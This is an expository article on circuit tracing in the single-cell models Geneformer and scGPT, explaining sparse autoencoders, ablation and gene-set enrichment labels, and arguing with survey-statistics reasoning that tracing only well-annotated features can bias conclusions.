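# Choosing features for circuit tracing by how well they are annotated, and whether the results hold for other features

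## Features, annotations and circuit tracing

Circuit tracing is a method from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A researcher switches off one internal component of a network, runs the rest, and records which later components change. Repeating this for many components produces a map of their dependencies, called a circuit. The components here are features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that are each active on only some inputs. People can often recognise what a feature represents, such as a topic in a language model or a cellular process in a biology model. Some features have an annotation, a label from outside the network, but many do not.

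Tracing takes a lot of computing time, so researchers often trace only the features with the best annotations. Circuits are also much easier to read when all their features have names. But whether a feature has a good label depends on what people already know as well as on the network, and features without one may behave differently. Two 2026 studies of Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of single human cells, allow a comparison. One traced 30 well-annotated features in each of four layers, and the other traced nearly every feature in a single layer.

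### Layers and the residual stream

Geneformer is a transformer, the design that also underlies most large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of words in a language model, genes in Geneformer) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The vector after layer 5 is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. The description of layers as reading from the stream and writing their results back to it comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers.

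Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a change at layer 5 can affect layer 17 by altering what the layers in between compute, or by remaining in the stream until it reaches layer 17. A tracing experiment that records only layers 5 and 17 does not distinguish these routes.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

A single number in the vector may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than numbers can give each concept its own direction, which is a particular mix of all the numbers. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that recovers such directions by rewriting a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) credits two 2023 papers, by Bricken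 and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues, with showing that SAEs could extract interpretable features from transformers.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained the SAEs behind the Geneformer work. The encoder turns a vector x into a longer list z of feature activities, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

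z = TopK(W(x − μ) + b)

x̂ = Dz + μ

Here μ is the average vector, and training adjusts W, b and D to make x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. For Geneformer, x has 1,152 entries, z has 4,608 and k is 32, so fewer than 1% of a layer's features are active at any one gene. Training doesn't use biological labels, which are added afterwards. Each layer has its own dictionary, and only 2–3% of the features in one layer have a close match in the next.

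As a toy example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Let k be 2, and let μ and b be zero. The encoder multiplies x by one row of weights per feature, say (1, −0.8) for A, (0, 1.2) for B and (−0.5, 0.6) for C. For x = (5, 5), the activities are 1, 6 and 0.5, so TopK keeps A and B. Decoding gives 1 × (1, 0) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.6, 4.8), which falls short of the original by (0.4, 0.2).

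Ablation means setting a feature's activity to zero and running the rest of the model. With B at zero, only A remains, and it decodes to (1, 0). The researcher subtracts the decoded vector from before the ablation, (1, 0) − (4.6, 4.8) = (−3.6, −4.8), and adds this difference to the original vector, which gives (1.4, 0.2). This removes B's contribution and keeps everything else, including the (0.4, 0.2) that the autoencoder never captured. Replacing the original vector with (1, 0) would also remove B, but it would lose that (0.4, 0.2).

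*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies an equivalent subtraction to the language models GPT-2, Gemma and Llama. Subtraction matters in Geneformer because Kendiukhov's SAEs account for only 77% to 85% of the variance in the stream, depending on the layer. Replacing the stream with the SAE's reconstruction would delete the remaining 15% to 23% along with the feature.

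Correlations are common inside a network, but two features that are often active together may just respond to the same input. Ablation changes one of them while holding the input fixed, so any downstream change is an effect of that feature.

### Geneformer and scGPT

Geneformer's input is the transcriptome of one cell, a record of how active each gene is. The genes are ranked, with those most active relative to their usual level at the top. During training, some genes are missing from the list, and the model learns to predict which ones belong in the gaps. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained the current versions on about 104 million human transcriptomes. The tracing studies use the largest version, which has 316 million parameters and 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17.

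scGPT is the usual companion. It has 12 layers and 512 numbers per gene, and its input gives each gene's level of activity directly instead of leaving it implicit in a rank. University Health Network's *Generative AI for Cellular Insights* puts its training data at 33 million normal human cells. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* picks the same pair because they are the most widely cited single-cell models with public checkpoints.

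Chen and colleagues left malignant cells and immortalised cell lines out of Geneformer's training data because these cells' many mutations may change what genes do. The main Geneformer tracing experiments used K562 cells, an immortalised leukaemia line, so the circuits they traced show how the model processes a kind of cell that was absent from its training.

These models attract interpretability researchers because biologists have spent decades cataloguing what genes do. Kendiukhov compared the genes that activate each feature most strongly with five databases. Gene Ontology groups genes by the biological process they take part in, KEGG and Reactome hold pathways, STRING records associations between proteins, and TRRUST lists transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) with the genes they regulate. Feature 3717 of layer 0 responds most to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes active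 in cell division, so the atlas labels it as a cell-cycle feature. Such labels are not unique, however, and the later tracing study calls the same feature "DNA Repair".

In Geneformer, 52.4% of features have at least one significant match. A well-annotated feature has many strong matches, a weakly annotated feature has one or a few, and an unannotated feature has none.

### What tracing produces and what it costs

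Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, applied the method to both models to produce a directed graph of features. The researcher ablates a source feature and draws an edge from it to any target feature in a later layer whose activity changes by enough, and consistently enough across cells, to pass set thresholds. Each edge has a size and a sign. For example, setting feature 3717 to zero reduces the activity of a DNA damage response feature in layer 1, so the edge between them is negative.

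The edges describe causal effects inside the model, which may not match gene regulation in living cells. Kendiukhov makes this distinction in the revised version, *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (*Bioinformatics*, June 2026), and treats the match as something to test.

Measuring more target features takes almost no extra compute. One run with a source feature ablated gives the responses of all the features in every later layer that has an SAE, so the targets don't have to be chosen in advance. Each additional source takes much more compute because it needs its own runs through the network, cell by cell. In the main Geneformer experiment, Kendiukhov traced 120 sources in 200 cells, which took 24,776 passes and 7.5 hours on a laptop. The 18 dictionaries together hold 82,944 features, and tracing all of those that have a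 later layer to affect would take roughly 200 days at the same rate.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) cut the time for one whole layer from about 20 days to 17.7 hours by storing the results of the unablated runs instead of recomputing them. Even so, the experiment used 20 cells instead of 200 and measured three later layers instead of twelve. A researcher who wants many cells and many layers still has to choose which source features to trace.

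### Three ways to choose sources

At each source layer, Kendiukhov selected the 30 features with the highest annotation quality score, which counts a feature's significant database matches and weights them by statistical strength. The stated purpose was to make the circuits interpretable, and rich labels at the source do let a reader ask straight away whether an edge makes biological sense. But the rule is much stricter than requiring a label. About 2,700 features in layer 0 have at least one match, so the 30 traced there are roughly the top 1% of annotated features, and the experiment leaves out ordinary annotated features as well as unannotated ones.

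Another option is to choose features by how often they are active. This requires only ordinary runs of the model, not labels, and it excludes features that never turn on in the sample and so leave nothing to ablate. In the layer-5 study, Kendiukhov kept every feature with an activation frequency of at least 0.001, which left 4,065 of 4,608. This threshold is lenient, since the average frequency is about 0.007 with 32 features active at a time. A stricter threshold, or a ranking by frequency, would be more selective and would introduce its own distortions, because a rarely active feature can still have a large effect when it turns on.

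The two rules can select quite different features. Kendiukhov also compared the traced circuits with a map of which features tend to be active together. The map's source features were chosen from a ranking by co-activation frequency, and none of them were source features in the traced circuits. This is less surprising if the map also had few source features, since two short lists from a dictionary of 4,608 features would rarely overlap by chance.

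Finally, a researcher can choose features by measured effect. Fully ablating every candidate would defeat the purpose of selecting, so the usual first step is attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much a specified change to a feature would alter some later quantity. One backward pass through the network gives estimates for many features at once, and the researcher can then check the largest by ablation. Marks and colleagues take this approach in their work on sparse feature circuits in language models, which Kendiukhov cites as a precedent. The drawback is that the ranking depends on which output the researcher chooses, since a feature that hardly matters for one output may be central to another.

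### The question as it arose in March 2026

The first version of the tracing study, from March 2026, lists as a limitation that "results on well-annotated features may not generalize to unannotated or weakly annotated features." Kendiukhov added that more exhaustive tracing might find circuits with different properties. The results in question include how many later features a typical source affects, whether ablation mostly lowers or raises them, and how often the two ends of an edge share a biological label. There is no reason to expect all of these to depend equally on annotation.

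A circuit traced from the 120 best-labelled features describes the whole model only if those features are representative of the more than 80,000 it contains. If they differ from the rest in what they affect, the circuit may reflect what biologists have catalogued more than how the model works.

Kendiukhov tested in two ways whether the results depended on choosing well-annotated features. In the layer-5 study, which appeared later the same month, Kendiukhov called the earlier choice of sources "annotation bias" and traced both annotated and unannotated features. For the June version of the original study, Kendiukhov repeated part of the tracing with 20 sources drawn at random from the features that already had annotations. This sample could include weakly annotated features but not unannotated ones.

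## Which features receive annotations and which do not

Kendiukhov used a statistical test to annotate 82,525 Geneformer features and 24,527 scGPT features, far too many to label by hand. The test's result depends on the feature and the state of biological knowledge, but also on settings such as the number of genes tested.

### The enrichment test

For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest mean activation and checked whether any database term covered more of them than chance would explain. A term is a process, pathway or other category together with its list of genes. The check is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. If there are N genes in total and K of them belong to the term, the probability that a random list of n genes contains at least k of the term's genes is

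p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i = k, k + 1, …, n

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Feature 3607 of layer 0, for example, responds most to RRM1, E2F1, MCM4, MCM6, RAD51 and other genes involved in copying and repairing DNA. Suppose, in round numbers, that there are 10,000 genes, a DNA replication term contains 100 of them, and five of those are among the feature's top 20. A random list of 20 would contain 0.2 of the term's genes on average, and the formula gives p = 0.0000012 for five or more. The p-value would be 0.00004 for four matching genes, 0.001 for three, and 0.017 for two.

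Each feature is tested against thousands of terms, so some will match by luck with p-values of 0.017 or lower. The atlas uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit these false matches. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which p is at most 0.05 × r/m, where m is the number of tests, and accepts every match up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones at 5% or less. If only one match is accepted out of 5,000 tests, its p-value must be 0.00001 or lower, which requires at least five shared genes.

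Four genes could still pass if several other terms had similarly small p-values. Small p-values often occur together because Gene Ontology terms are nested, so a gene listed under DNA replication also belongs to broader terms. An annotated Geneformer feature matches about eight terms on average, but Kendiukhov's tracing study reports that feature 3717 shares 113 terms with a single layer-1 feature. The annotation quality score adds up matches, so it favours features whose genes belong to finely subdivided areas of biology.

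Gene Ontology and Reactome, two of the five databases, supply 88% of the significant matches in Kendiukhov's supplementary tables. TRRUST, the only one of the five devoted to gene regulation, supplies less than 1%. An annotation usually means that a feature's top genes take part in the same process, and rarely that one of them controls the others.

### Annotation rates by model and layer

In scGPT, 7,595 features (31.0%) have at least one significant match, compared with 52.4% in Geneformer. Geneformer's rate starts at 58.6% in layer 0, falls to 45.4% in layer 8, rises to 56.2% in layer 11, and then declines unevenly to 47.0% in layer 17. scGPT's rate stays between 28.7% and 33.9% across its layers.

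Kendiukhov interprets the dip in Geneformer's annotation rates as a sign of abstraction. On this account, early layers represent molecular machinery that matches database categories well, middle layers hold intermediate results that match no single category, and layers 10 to 12 represent broader programmes such as cell differentiation. This is plausible, but much of the evidence for it is the annotation rates themselves.

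The gap between the two models is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov trained Geneformer's SAEs on K562 cells and scGPT's on immune, kidney and lung cells, and scGPT's dictionaries are less than half the size. A third model, AIDO.Cell, has a higher rate than either. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model*, about 64% of SAE features in one of its layers have significant Gene Ontology matches, compared with about 34% of the layer's raw activations.

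*SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a post about the same work, points out that a feature can count as annotated by matching a term as general as "cellular process". It also compares the SAE with independent component analysis, an older and simpler way of splitting activity into components, whose components matched terms that were about as specific. A specific label therefore shows that a feature's top genes belong together, but many methods can find such groups, and the label doesn't show that the model relies on the feature.

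### Persistent features rarely have annotations

The atlas contains two comparisons that suggest annotated features differ from the rest in more than their labels.

Layer-0 features that appear in many layers are annotated much less often than those that appear in few. Kendiukhov compared the direction of each layer-0 feature with the directions in later dictionaries and counted a match when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.7 (1 means the same direction). Of the layer-0 features, 98.2% are transient, meaning that they appear in at most three layers, and 59.6% of these have an annotation. The other 1.8% appear in four to ten layers, and only 3.7% of these have an annotation, or about three of roughly 80 features.

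This group is small, and the comparison covers only features that start in layer 0. But a persistent feature could plausibly behave differently under ablation. Its direction is still in use several layers later, so removing it from the stream may directly change the matching features there. Choosing sources by annotation would exclude almost all persistent features.

The other comparison uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions along which the stream varies most. Only 189 Geneformer features, or 0.2%, align with one of the top 50 SVD directions in their layer. Of these, 14.3% have an annotation, compared with 52.5% of the remaining features. Kendiukhov takes this difference as evidence that SAEs find biology that SVD misses. The low rate also means that features along some of the strongest directions in the stream usually have no annotation.

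### What unannotated features have in common with the rest

Between 41% and 55% of the features in each Geneformer layer have no annotation. Kendiukhov examined these features in layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 to find out whether they are noise.

One test grouped unannotated features with similar top-20 gene lists, and only 2–3% formed groups of their own. Some of these groups represented ribosomal proteins or the assembly of mitochondrial complexes, both of which biologists know well. Some unannotated features may therefore represent familiar biology and have narrowly missed the threshold for annotation.

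The other test measured which features tend to be active together. For each pair, Kendiukhov calculated the pointwise mutual information, log₂ of P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)), which is positive when features i and j are active together more often than they would be if they were independent. A clustering algorithm then divided each layer's features into 6 to 12 groups called co-activation modules. Between 95% and 98.5% of unannotated features fell into a module that also contained annotated ones.

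Kendiukhov gives three reasons to treat this as weak evidence. A few large modules cover 96–99.5% of all features, so almost any unannotated feature would share a module with annotated ones. Features may also be active together because they share statistical properties rather than biology. And no experiment tested whether unannotated features respond to the same genetic perturbations as their neighbours. The result suggests that most unannotated features are not random noise, but it doesn't show that they have biological meaning.

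The counts in Kendiukhov's supplement, combined with the atlas's totals, also reveal a difference that the high percentages hide:

| Layer | Unannotated features | Share in a module with annotated features | Features in no module | Of these, unannotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,906 | 98.4% | 31 | 30 |
| 5 | 2,193 | 95.3% | 104 | 103 |
| 11 | 2,015 | 98.5% | 33 | 28 |
| 17 | 2,426 | 96.2% | 106 | 75 |

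Unannotated features make up 47% of all features in these layers but 86% of those outside every module (236 of 274). So most unannotated features resemble annotated ones on this measure, but a small minority do not. Tracing only annotated sources would leave out nearly all of that minority.

Some unannotated features also have strong links across layers. The supplement lists nine of the strongest co-activation links that start from an annotated feature, and five of these end at an unannotated one. The strongest connects a layer-0 feature for protein processing to an unannotated feature in layer 5, with a score of 11.1. The two are active together about 2,200 times more often than independent features would be. Only rare features can score this high, because each can be active at no more than one position in 2,200. The link makes it unlikely that the layer-5 feature is noise, but it provides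 little evidence about more common unannotated features.

### Why a feature may have no annotation

Some unannotated features may be artefacts of the SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs trained on identical data learn different features when their random initialisations differ. But poor reconstruction is unlikely to be the main cause of missing annotations. Geneformer's SAEs explain only 76.9% of the variance in layer 16, close to the lowest of any layer, yet 54.7% of that layer's features are annotated. Layer 8 has better reconstruction but the lowest annotation rate.

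A feature can also represent something real that isn't biological. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* finds both biological and technical signals in Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation. The technical signals could come, for example, from differences in how laboratories process cells, and no pathway database would have a term for them.

Some unannotated features may also be mixtures of concepts. A mixture of two well-known processes would probably still get a label, because if ten of the top 20 genes belonged to one process and ten to the other, both terms would pass easily. A mixture of more processes can go unlabeled. In the example above, a feature with three genes from each of six processes would have a p-value of about 0.001 for each process, and none would survive the correction. Kendiukhov's plots of co-activation in layer 11 may fit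 this explanation, since unannotated features gather in the middle, between the modules. But features that belong to no module gather there too, so a feature's position alone doesn't show that it is a mixture.

A feature that represents an abstraction could have the same scattered list of top genes as a meaningless mixture. For example, a middle-layer feature might be active whenever a cell is under any kind of stress, so its top genes would come from many pathways. Telling the two apart requires evidence beyond the gene list used in the test, such as the effect of ablating the feature.

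Finally, the top genes may belong together in a way that biologists haven't yet recorded. If curators had assigned only two of the five DNA replication genes in the example to the term, the p-value would be 0.017 instead of 0.0000012, and the feature would lose its annotation even though Geneformer hadn't changed.

These causes affect tracing differently. Ablating an artefact should change few later features, while ablating an abstraction that later layers use could change many. A feature that lacks annotation only because its genes are understudied might behave just like an annotated one. A missing label alone is not enough to tell these kinds of feature apart.

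### Study bias in gene and protein databases

The databases are much more complete for some genes than for others. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured the imbalance with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every gene has the same number of annotations and approaches 1 when one gene has them all. Gene Ontology grew from 32,259 annotations of human genes in 2001 to 185,276 in 2017, and its Gini coefficient rose from 0.25 to 0.47. Reactome's coefficient was 0.33. Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018) reported in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* that 58% of Gene Ontology annotations belong to 16% of human genes.

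Haynes and colleagues describe how enrichment tests help maintain this inequality. A researcher runs a large experiment, tests the resulting genes for enrichment, and follows up those that belong to a significant term. This adds annotations to genes that already had some, while genes without annotations drop out because the software can't connect them to a term. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of improvement in recent years. For biological processes, the part of Gene Ontology that the atlas uses, the Gini coefficient stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 from 2013 to 2022.

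The neglected genes also differ from the others biologically. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied human genes with a random sample from the less-studied half. Median expression was 21.1 normalised transcripts per million in the most-studied genes and 5.5 in the less-studied ones, which were also active in fewer tissues and tended to have evolved more recently. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer* (Maertens, Tran and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that, among genes implicated in cancer, the poorly studied ones are more likely to exist only in primates. Features that respond to neglected genes would therefore differ from annotated features in what they represent as well as in whether they have a label.

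None of these studies looked at Geneformer. The effect may be smaller there, because little-studied genes are often active in only a few tissues, and genes that K562 cells don't express can't appear in any feature's top 20. Counting the annotations that each unannotated feature's top genes have would test this directly. If the counts were as high as for annotated features, study bias could explain few of the missing labels.

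The choice of which proteins to test can distort conclusions about protein interaction networks. Biologists often find a protein's partners by using it as bait and recording which other proteins bind to it. In *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements*, Schaefer, Serrano and Andrade-Navarro (2015) found a correlation of 0.52 between the number of studies that had used a protein as bait and its number of known partners. Proteins involved in cancer appeared to have far more partners than others (p < 10⁻¹⁶). When they were compared with proteins used as bait equally often, the difference in means was no longer significant (p = 0.063). The difference in medians remained significant, so the bias accounted for much of the original difference but perhaps not all of it.

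Uneven testing can even make a network appear to have hubs. In *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) simulated 16,777 proteins with no true interactions. They used each protein as bait as often as real researchers had, and gave every test a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,700. The resulting network had a few proteins with very many partners and many with few, as published networks do.

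In the layer-5 study, Kendiukhov compares tracing only annotated features to this kind of study bias. The comparison is useful but inexact. Popular proteins gain false partners because researchers test them more often, whereas selective tracing tests every chosen feature in the same number of cells. It therefore doesn't give annotated features extra edges through repeated testing, but it leaves the edges that start from other features unmeasured. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* offers a closer parallel. It reports that large experiments detect understudied genes, but researchers drop them when choosing which results to report. Similarly, in circuit tracing, the SAE finds unannotated features, but the researcher leaves them out when choosing which features to trace.

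### How the label depends on the pipeline

The layer-5 study describes a different labelling procedure from the atlas. For each feature, Kendiukhov lists the 50 genes whose embeddings (the vectors that represent genes in the model) are most similar to the feature's direction, whereas the atlas uses the 20 genes that activate the feature most strongly. The test then uses three databases, leaving out STRING and TRRUST. With this procedure, 53.8% of the 4,065 traced features are annotated. The atlas's figure for layer 5 is similar, at 52.1%, but the two procedures could still label different features.

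The length of the gene list can determine whether a feature gets a label. In the DNA replication example, five matching genes out of 20 gave a p-value of 0.0000012. If the list grows to 50 genes and none of the additional 30 belong to the term, the p-value rises about a hundredfold, to 0.00013, and the match no longer passes the significance cutoff on its own. For a feature that responds to many genes of one process, a longer list could instead lower the p-value. The AIDO.Cell project sets the list length for each feature according to how widely its activity is spread across genes. The median is about 25 genes, but some features have only one and others have thousands.

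The databases also change over time. In a case study in *FunSet*, a list of likely cancer genes matched 630 Gene Ontology terms in the 2018 version of the database. Of these matches, 364 were new since the 2013 version, and 64 earlier matches had disappeared. Tomczak and colleagues also found low consistency between early and recent versions across 104 disease analyses. But *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* describes an earlier study in which the matches were fairly stable if similar terms counted as the same. A feature's general theme may therefore stay the same after an update that changes its exact terms. A score based on the number of matches is more likely to change, because it can nearly double when curators subdivide a subject.

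Language-model features have no equivalent of a gene database, so researchers usually use language models to label them. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and a second model scores how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on other texts. Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much these scores depend on the procedure by changing the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanations and the wording of the explanations. They used four kinds of score and about 250 features per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

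The random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Simulation scores measure the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The researchers also calculated what share of the variance came from stable differences between features, and treated anything below 0.5 as poor. When only the draw of examples changed, this share was about zero for simulation and 0.35 for the most stable of the four scores. Rewording the explanations had much less effect, leaving simulation's share at 0.86.

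Averages over many features were much steadier than the scores of individual features. Mean simulation scores stayed between 0.57 and 0.71 across four very different collections of text. But for three of the four scores, the top ten features from one draw of examples overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as two random selections would. These scores can therefore support rough statements about a whole dictionary, but a researcher who picks the top ten features to trace may get a different ten after redrawing the examples.

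Gene enrichment is probably more stable, since it averages activity over many positions and involves no language model, but its rankings would change with the database version and the length of the gene list. Unstable rankings can reduce selection bias, because choosing the top features by a score that is mostly noise is close to choosing at random, but this also removes the reason for using the score. A stable score reliably finds features with clear labels but is more likely to leave out the same kinds of features every time.

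## The theory: when choosing by annotation distorts a result

Leaving out the same kinds of features every time distorts a result only if those features behave differently from the ones that remain. Survey statisticians have a formula for this distortion, which also arises when some people never answer a questionnaire. In circuit tracing, the population is all the features in a layer, and the traced features correspond to the people who answered.

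### The bias in an average

Suppose a researcher wants the mean number of edges per source feature. Let s be the share of features that the researcher traces, A the mean for those features, and B the mean for the rest. The mean for the whole layer is sA + (1 − s)B, so reporting A gives an error of

A − [sA + (1 − s)B] = (1 − s)(A − B)

The bias is therefore the share of features not traced, multiplied by the difference between the traced and untraced means. Bose (2001), in *Nonresponse Bias Analyses at the National Center for Education Statistics*, gives the same formula for surveys, with the nonresponse rate in place of the untraced share.

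If half the features in a layer are annotated and the researcher traces only those, the bias in the mean number of edges per feature is 0.5, the share left out, times the difference between the two groups' means. If both groups average 340 edges, the bias is 0.5 × 0 = 0, even though half the layer is left out. If the annotated features average 400 edges and the others 280, the bias is 0.5 × 120 = 60, and the researcher reports 400 when the true mean is 340.

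The share of a sample that is missing does not reliably predict how biased an estimate will be. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. In another comparison, surveys with response rates of 25% and 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 items. But people who do volunteer work also answer surveys more often, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate volunteering. Because bias differs from one estimate to another, choosing features by annotation could overstate the number of edges per feature while getting the share of negative edges right.

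When the result is a share of edges, the population consists of edges instead of features. Suppose 80% of edges from annotated features are negative, compared with 70% of edges from unannotated features. If the two groups have equally many features, with 400 edges per annotated feature and 280 per unannotated feature, then 41% of all edges start at an unannotated feature. Tracing only annotated features therefore overstates the negative share by 0.41 × 10, or about 4 percentage points.

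Tracing more annotated features doesn't remove the bias. In the example with means of 400 and 280, suppose the annotated features have a standard deviation of 300. A random 30 of them with a mean of 400 would give a 95% confidence interval of 293 to 507, which contains the true value of 340. Tracing 2,304 of them, half of a Geneformer layer, would narrow the interval to 388 to 412, which excludes it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if the sampled share of the population and the strength of the selection stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

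Meng also rewrites the error in a form that suits selection by a score:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population sampled, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between that quantity and being in the sample. The identity holds exactly however the sample is chosen. In Meng's analysis of the 2016 US election, a ρ of about −0.005 made an estimate from some 2.3 million people's answers about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

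For 30 features out of 4,608, the middle factor is 12.4. If σ is 300, a correlation of 0.05 gives an error of 185 edges. A random sample of 30 would typically have a correlation of about 0.015, positive or negative, and an error of about 55 edges. A weak link between annotation quality and edge count could therefore cause a much larger error than random sampling typically would.

### Choosing the top of the ranking

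Tracing only the features with the highest annotation quality scores, as Kendiukhov did in the selective study, can bias the results very differently from tracing every annotated feature.

Suppose annotated and unannotated features both average 340 edges, but the 1% of features with the highest scores average 700. The remaining annotated features then average 333. Comparing annotated with unannotated features shows no difference, and tracing every annotated feature gives the correct mean. Tracing only the top 1% overstates the mean by 360 edges.

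The top features could also have unusually few edges, which would reverse the bias. In both cases, the best-annotated features may be atypical even if annotated features are typical on average. Checking this requires looking at how edge counts change along the ranking, especially near the top.

### Missed hubs and small samples

Tracing only annotated features can give an unbiased average but poor coverage. Suppose a layer has 4,000 features, of which 80 are hubs. Half the hubs and half the other features are annotated, and the annotated and unannotated features have the same mean number of edges. Tracing all 2,000 annotated features gives the correct mean but misses 40 hubs, which matters if the aim is to find the features that later layers depend on most.

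A random sample of 30 features from the same layer has no systematic bias, but it has a 54% chance of containing no hubs. If it contains one hub with 2,000 edges, that hub raises the sample mean by about 55. With so few features, the researcher learns little about hubs and gets an imprecise average.

The last problem is that measures such as biological coherence have no value for an edge unless both ends have annotations. Tracing every feature in the layer does not solve this. The table shows which problems remain for each choice of sources.

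| Problem | 30 best-annotated | All annotated | 30 at random | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased average | Possible | Possible | No | No |
| Missed hubs | Yes | Yes, unannotated ones | Yes | No |
| Imprecise estimates | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No coherence value for edges without labels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The term "annotation bias" can make the first two rows hard to tell apart. Kendiukhov uses it in the layer-5 study after finding that 8 of the 20 features with the most edges are unannotated. Tracing only annotated features would have missed all eight, which is good evidence of poor coverage. But about 46% of all the traced features are unannotated too, so the finding isn't evidence of a biased average.

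### Coherence when both ends need a label

All the source features in the main selective experiment had annotations, but 20,940 of the 52,116 edges ended at an unannotated feature. Kendiukhov left these edges out and found that 52.9% of the other 31,176 connected features with a shared database term. The share for all edges could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the omitted edges connect biologically related features, to 72%, if all of them do.

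The true share is probably below 52.9%. Some targets lack annotations because biologists haven't catalogued their genes, but others lack them because they respond to a scattered mixture of genes. A source is less likely to be related to one of these mixed targets than to a target with a clear theme.

The number of terms also affects coherence. Suppose a database has 1,000 equally common terms and every annotated target has eight of them, chosen at random. The chance that a source with a terms shares at least one with a given target is

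1 − C(1000 − a, 8) / C(1000, 8)

The probability that a source shares a term with an annotated target by chance is 6% if the source has 8 terms, 34% if it has 50, and 57% if it has 100. Selecting the sources with the most terms could therefore raise coherence from 6% to 57% without any biological relationship between the features. If a source with 100 terms has 100 edges, and 60 of them end at annotated targets, about 34 edges will connect features that share a term by chance. Coherence is calculated from only the 60 edges with annotated targets, which gives 57%, whereas dividing by all 100 edges would give 34%.

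Real terms are nested and vary greatly in breadth, so these percentages don't apply directly to Geneformer. But two studies of proteins found the same effect with real terms. In *Revealing and avoiding bias in semantic similarity scores for protein pairs*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2010) drew 10,000 random pairs of term groups at each size from 1 to 10. The number of shared terms rose linearly with group size, and the other 13 similarity measures they tested rose too.

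Kulmanov and Hoehndorf (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of annotation size on measures of semantic similarity*, replaced the annotations of yeast proteins with random terms, keeping the number for each protein the same. They used the similarity between proteins' annotations to predict which proteins interact. Predictions from the real annotations scored 0.69 and those from the random ones scored 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Well-studied proteins have both more annotations and more known interactions, so the number of annotations alone could produce most of the apparent success.

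Kendiukhov describes the 52.9% as "far above what would be expected by chance" because there are thousands of possible terms. But the March study gives no chance rate for features with equally many terms, and the source features were chosen for having many. Wang and colleagues corrected for the number of terms by comparing each similarity score with the scores of random term groups of the same sizes. When they sorted disease genes into 21 clusters, the correction raised the number of clusters that matched a disease category from 6 to 16. So accounting for the number of terms can reveal real relationships as well as remove false ones.

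Epidemiologists know a related problem from hospital data. *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) cites Berkson's 1946 demonstration that two diseases can be associated among hospital patients even if they are independent in the whole population, partly because either disease can put a person in hospital. Coherence also depends on a selected group, since an edge counts only if both its ends have labels. But in the example above, the mechanism is different, because having more terms directly raises the chance of a match. The hospital bias comes from conditioning on a common effect, and *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) notes that selection bias can also arise in other ways.

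### Why observation does not determine the effect of an ablation

If researchers could tell from a feature's label what ablating it would do, they could estimate the difference between traced and untraced features without tracing any more of them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observational evidence generally can't establish what ablating a feature would do. They study language models, where researchers often find features by correlating their activity with a behaviour and then steer or ablate them to change that behaviour.

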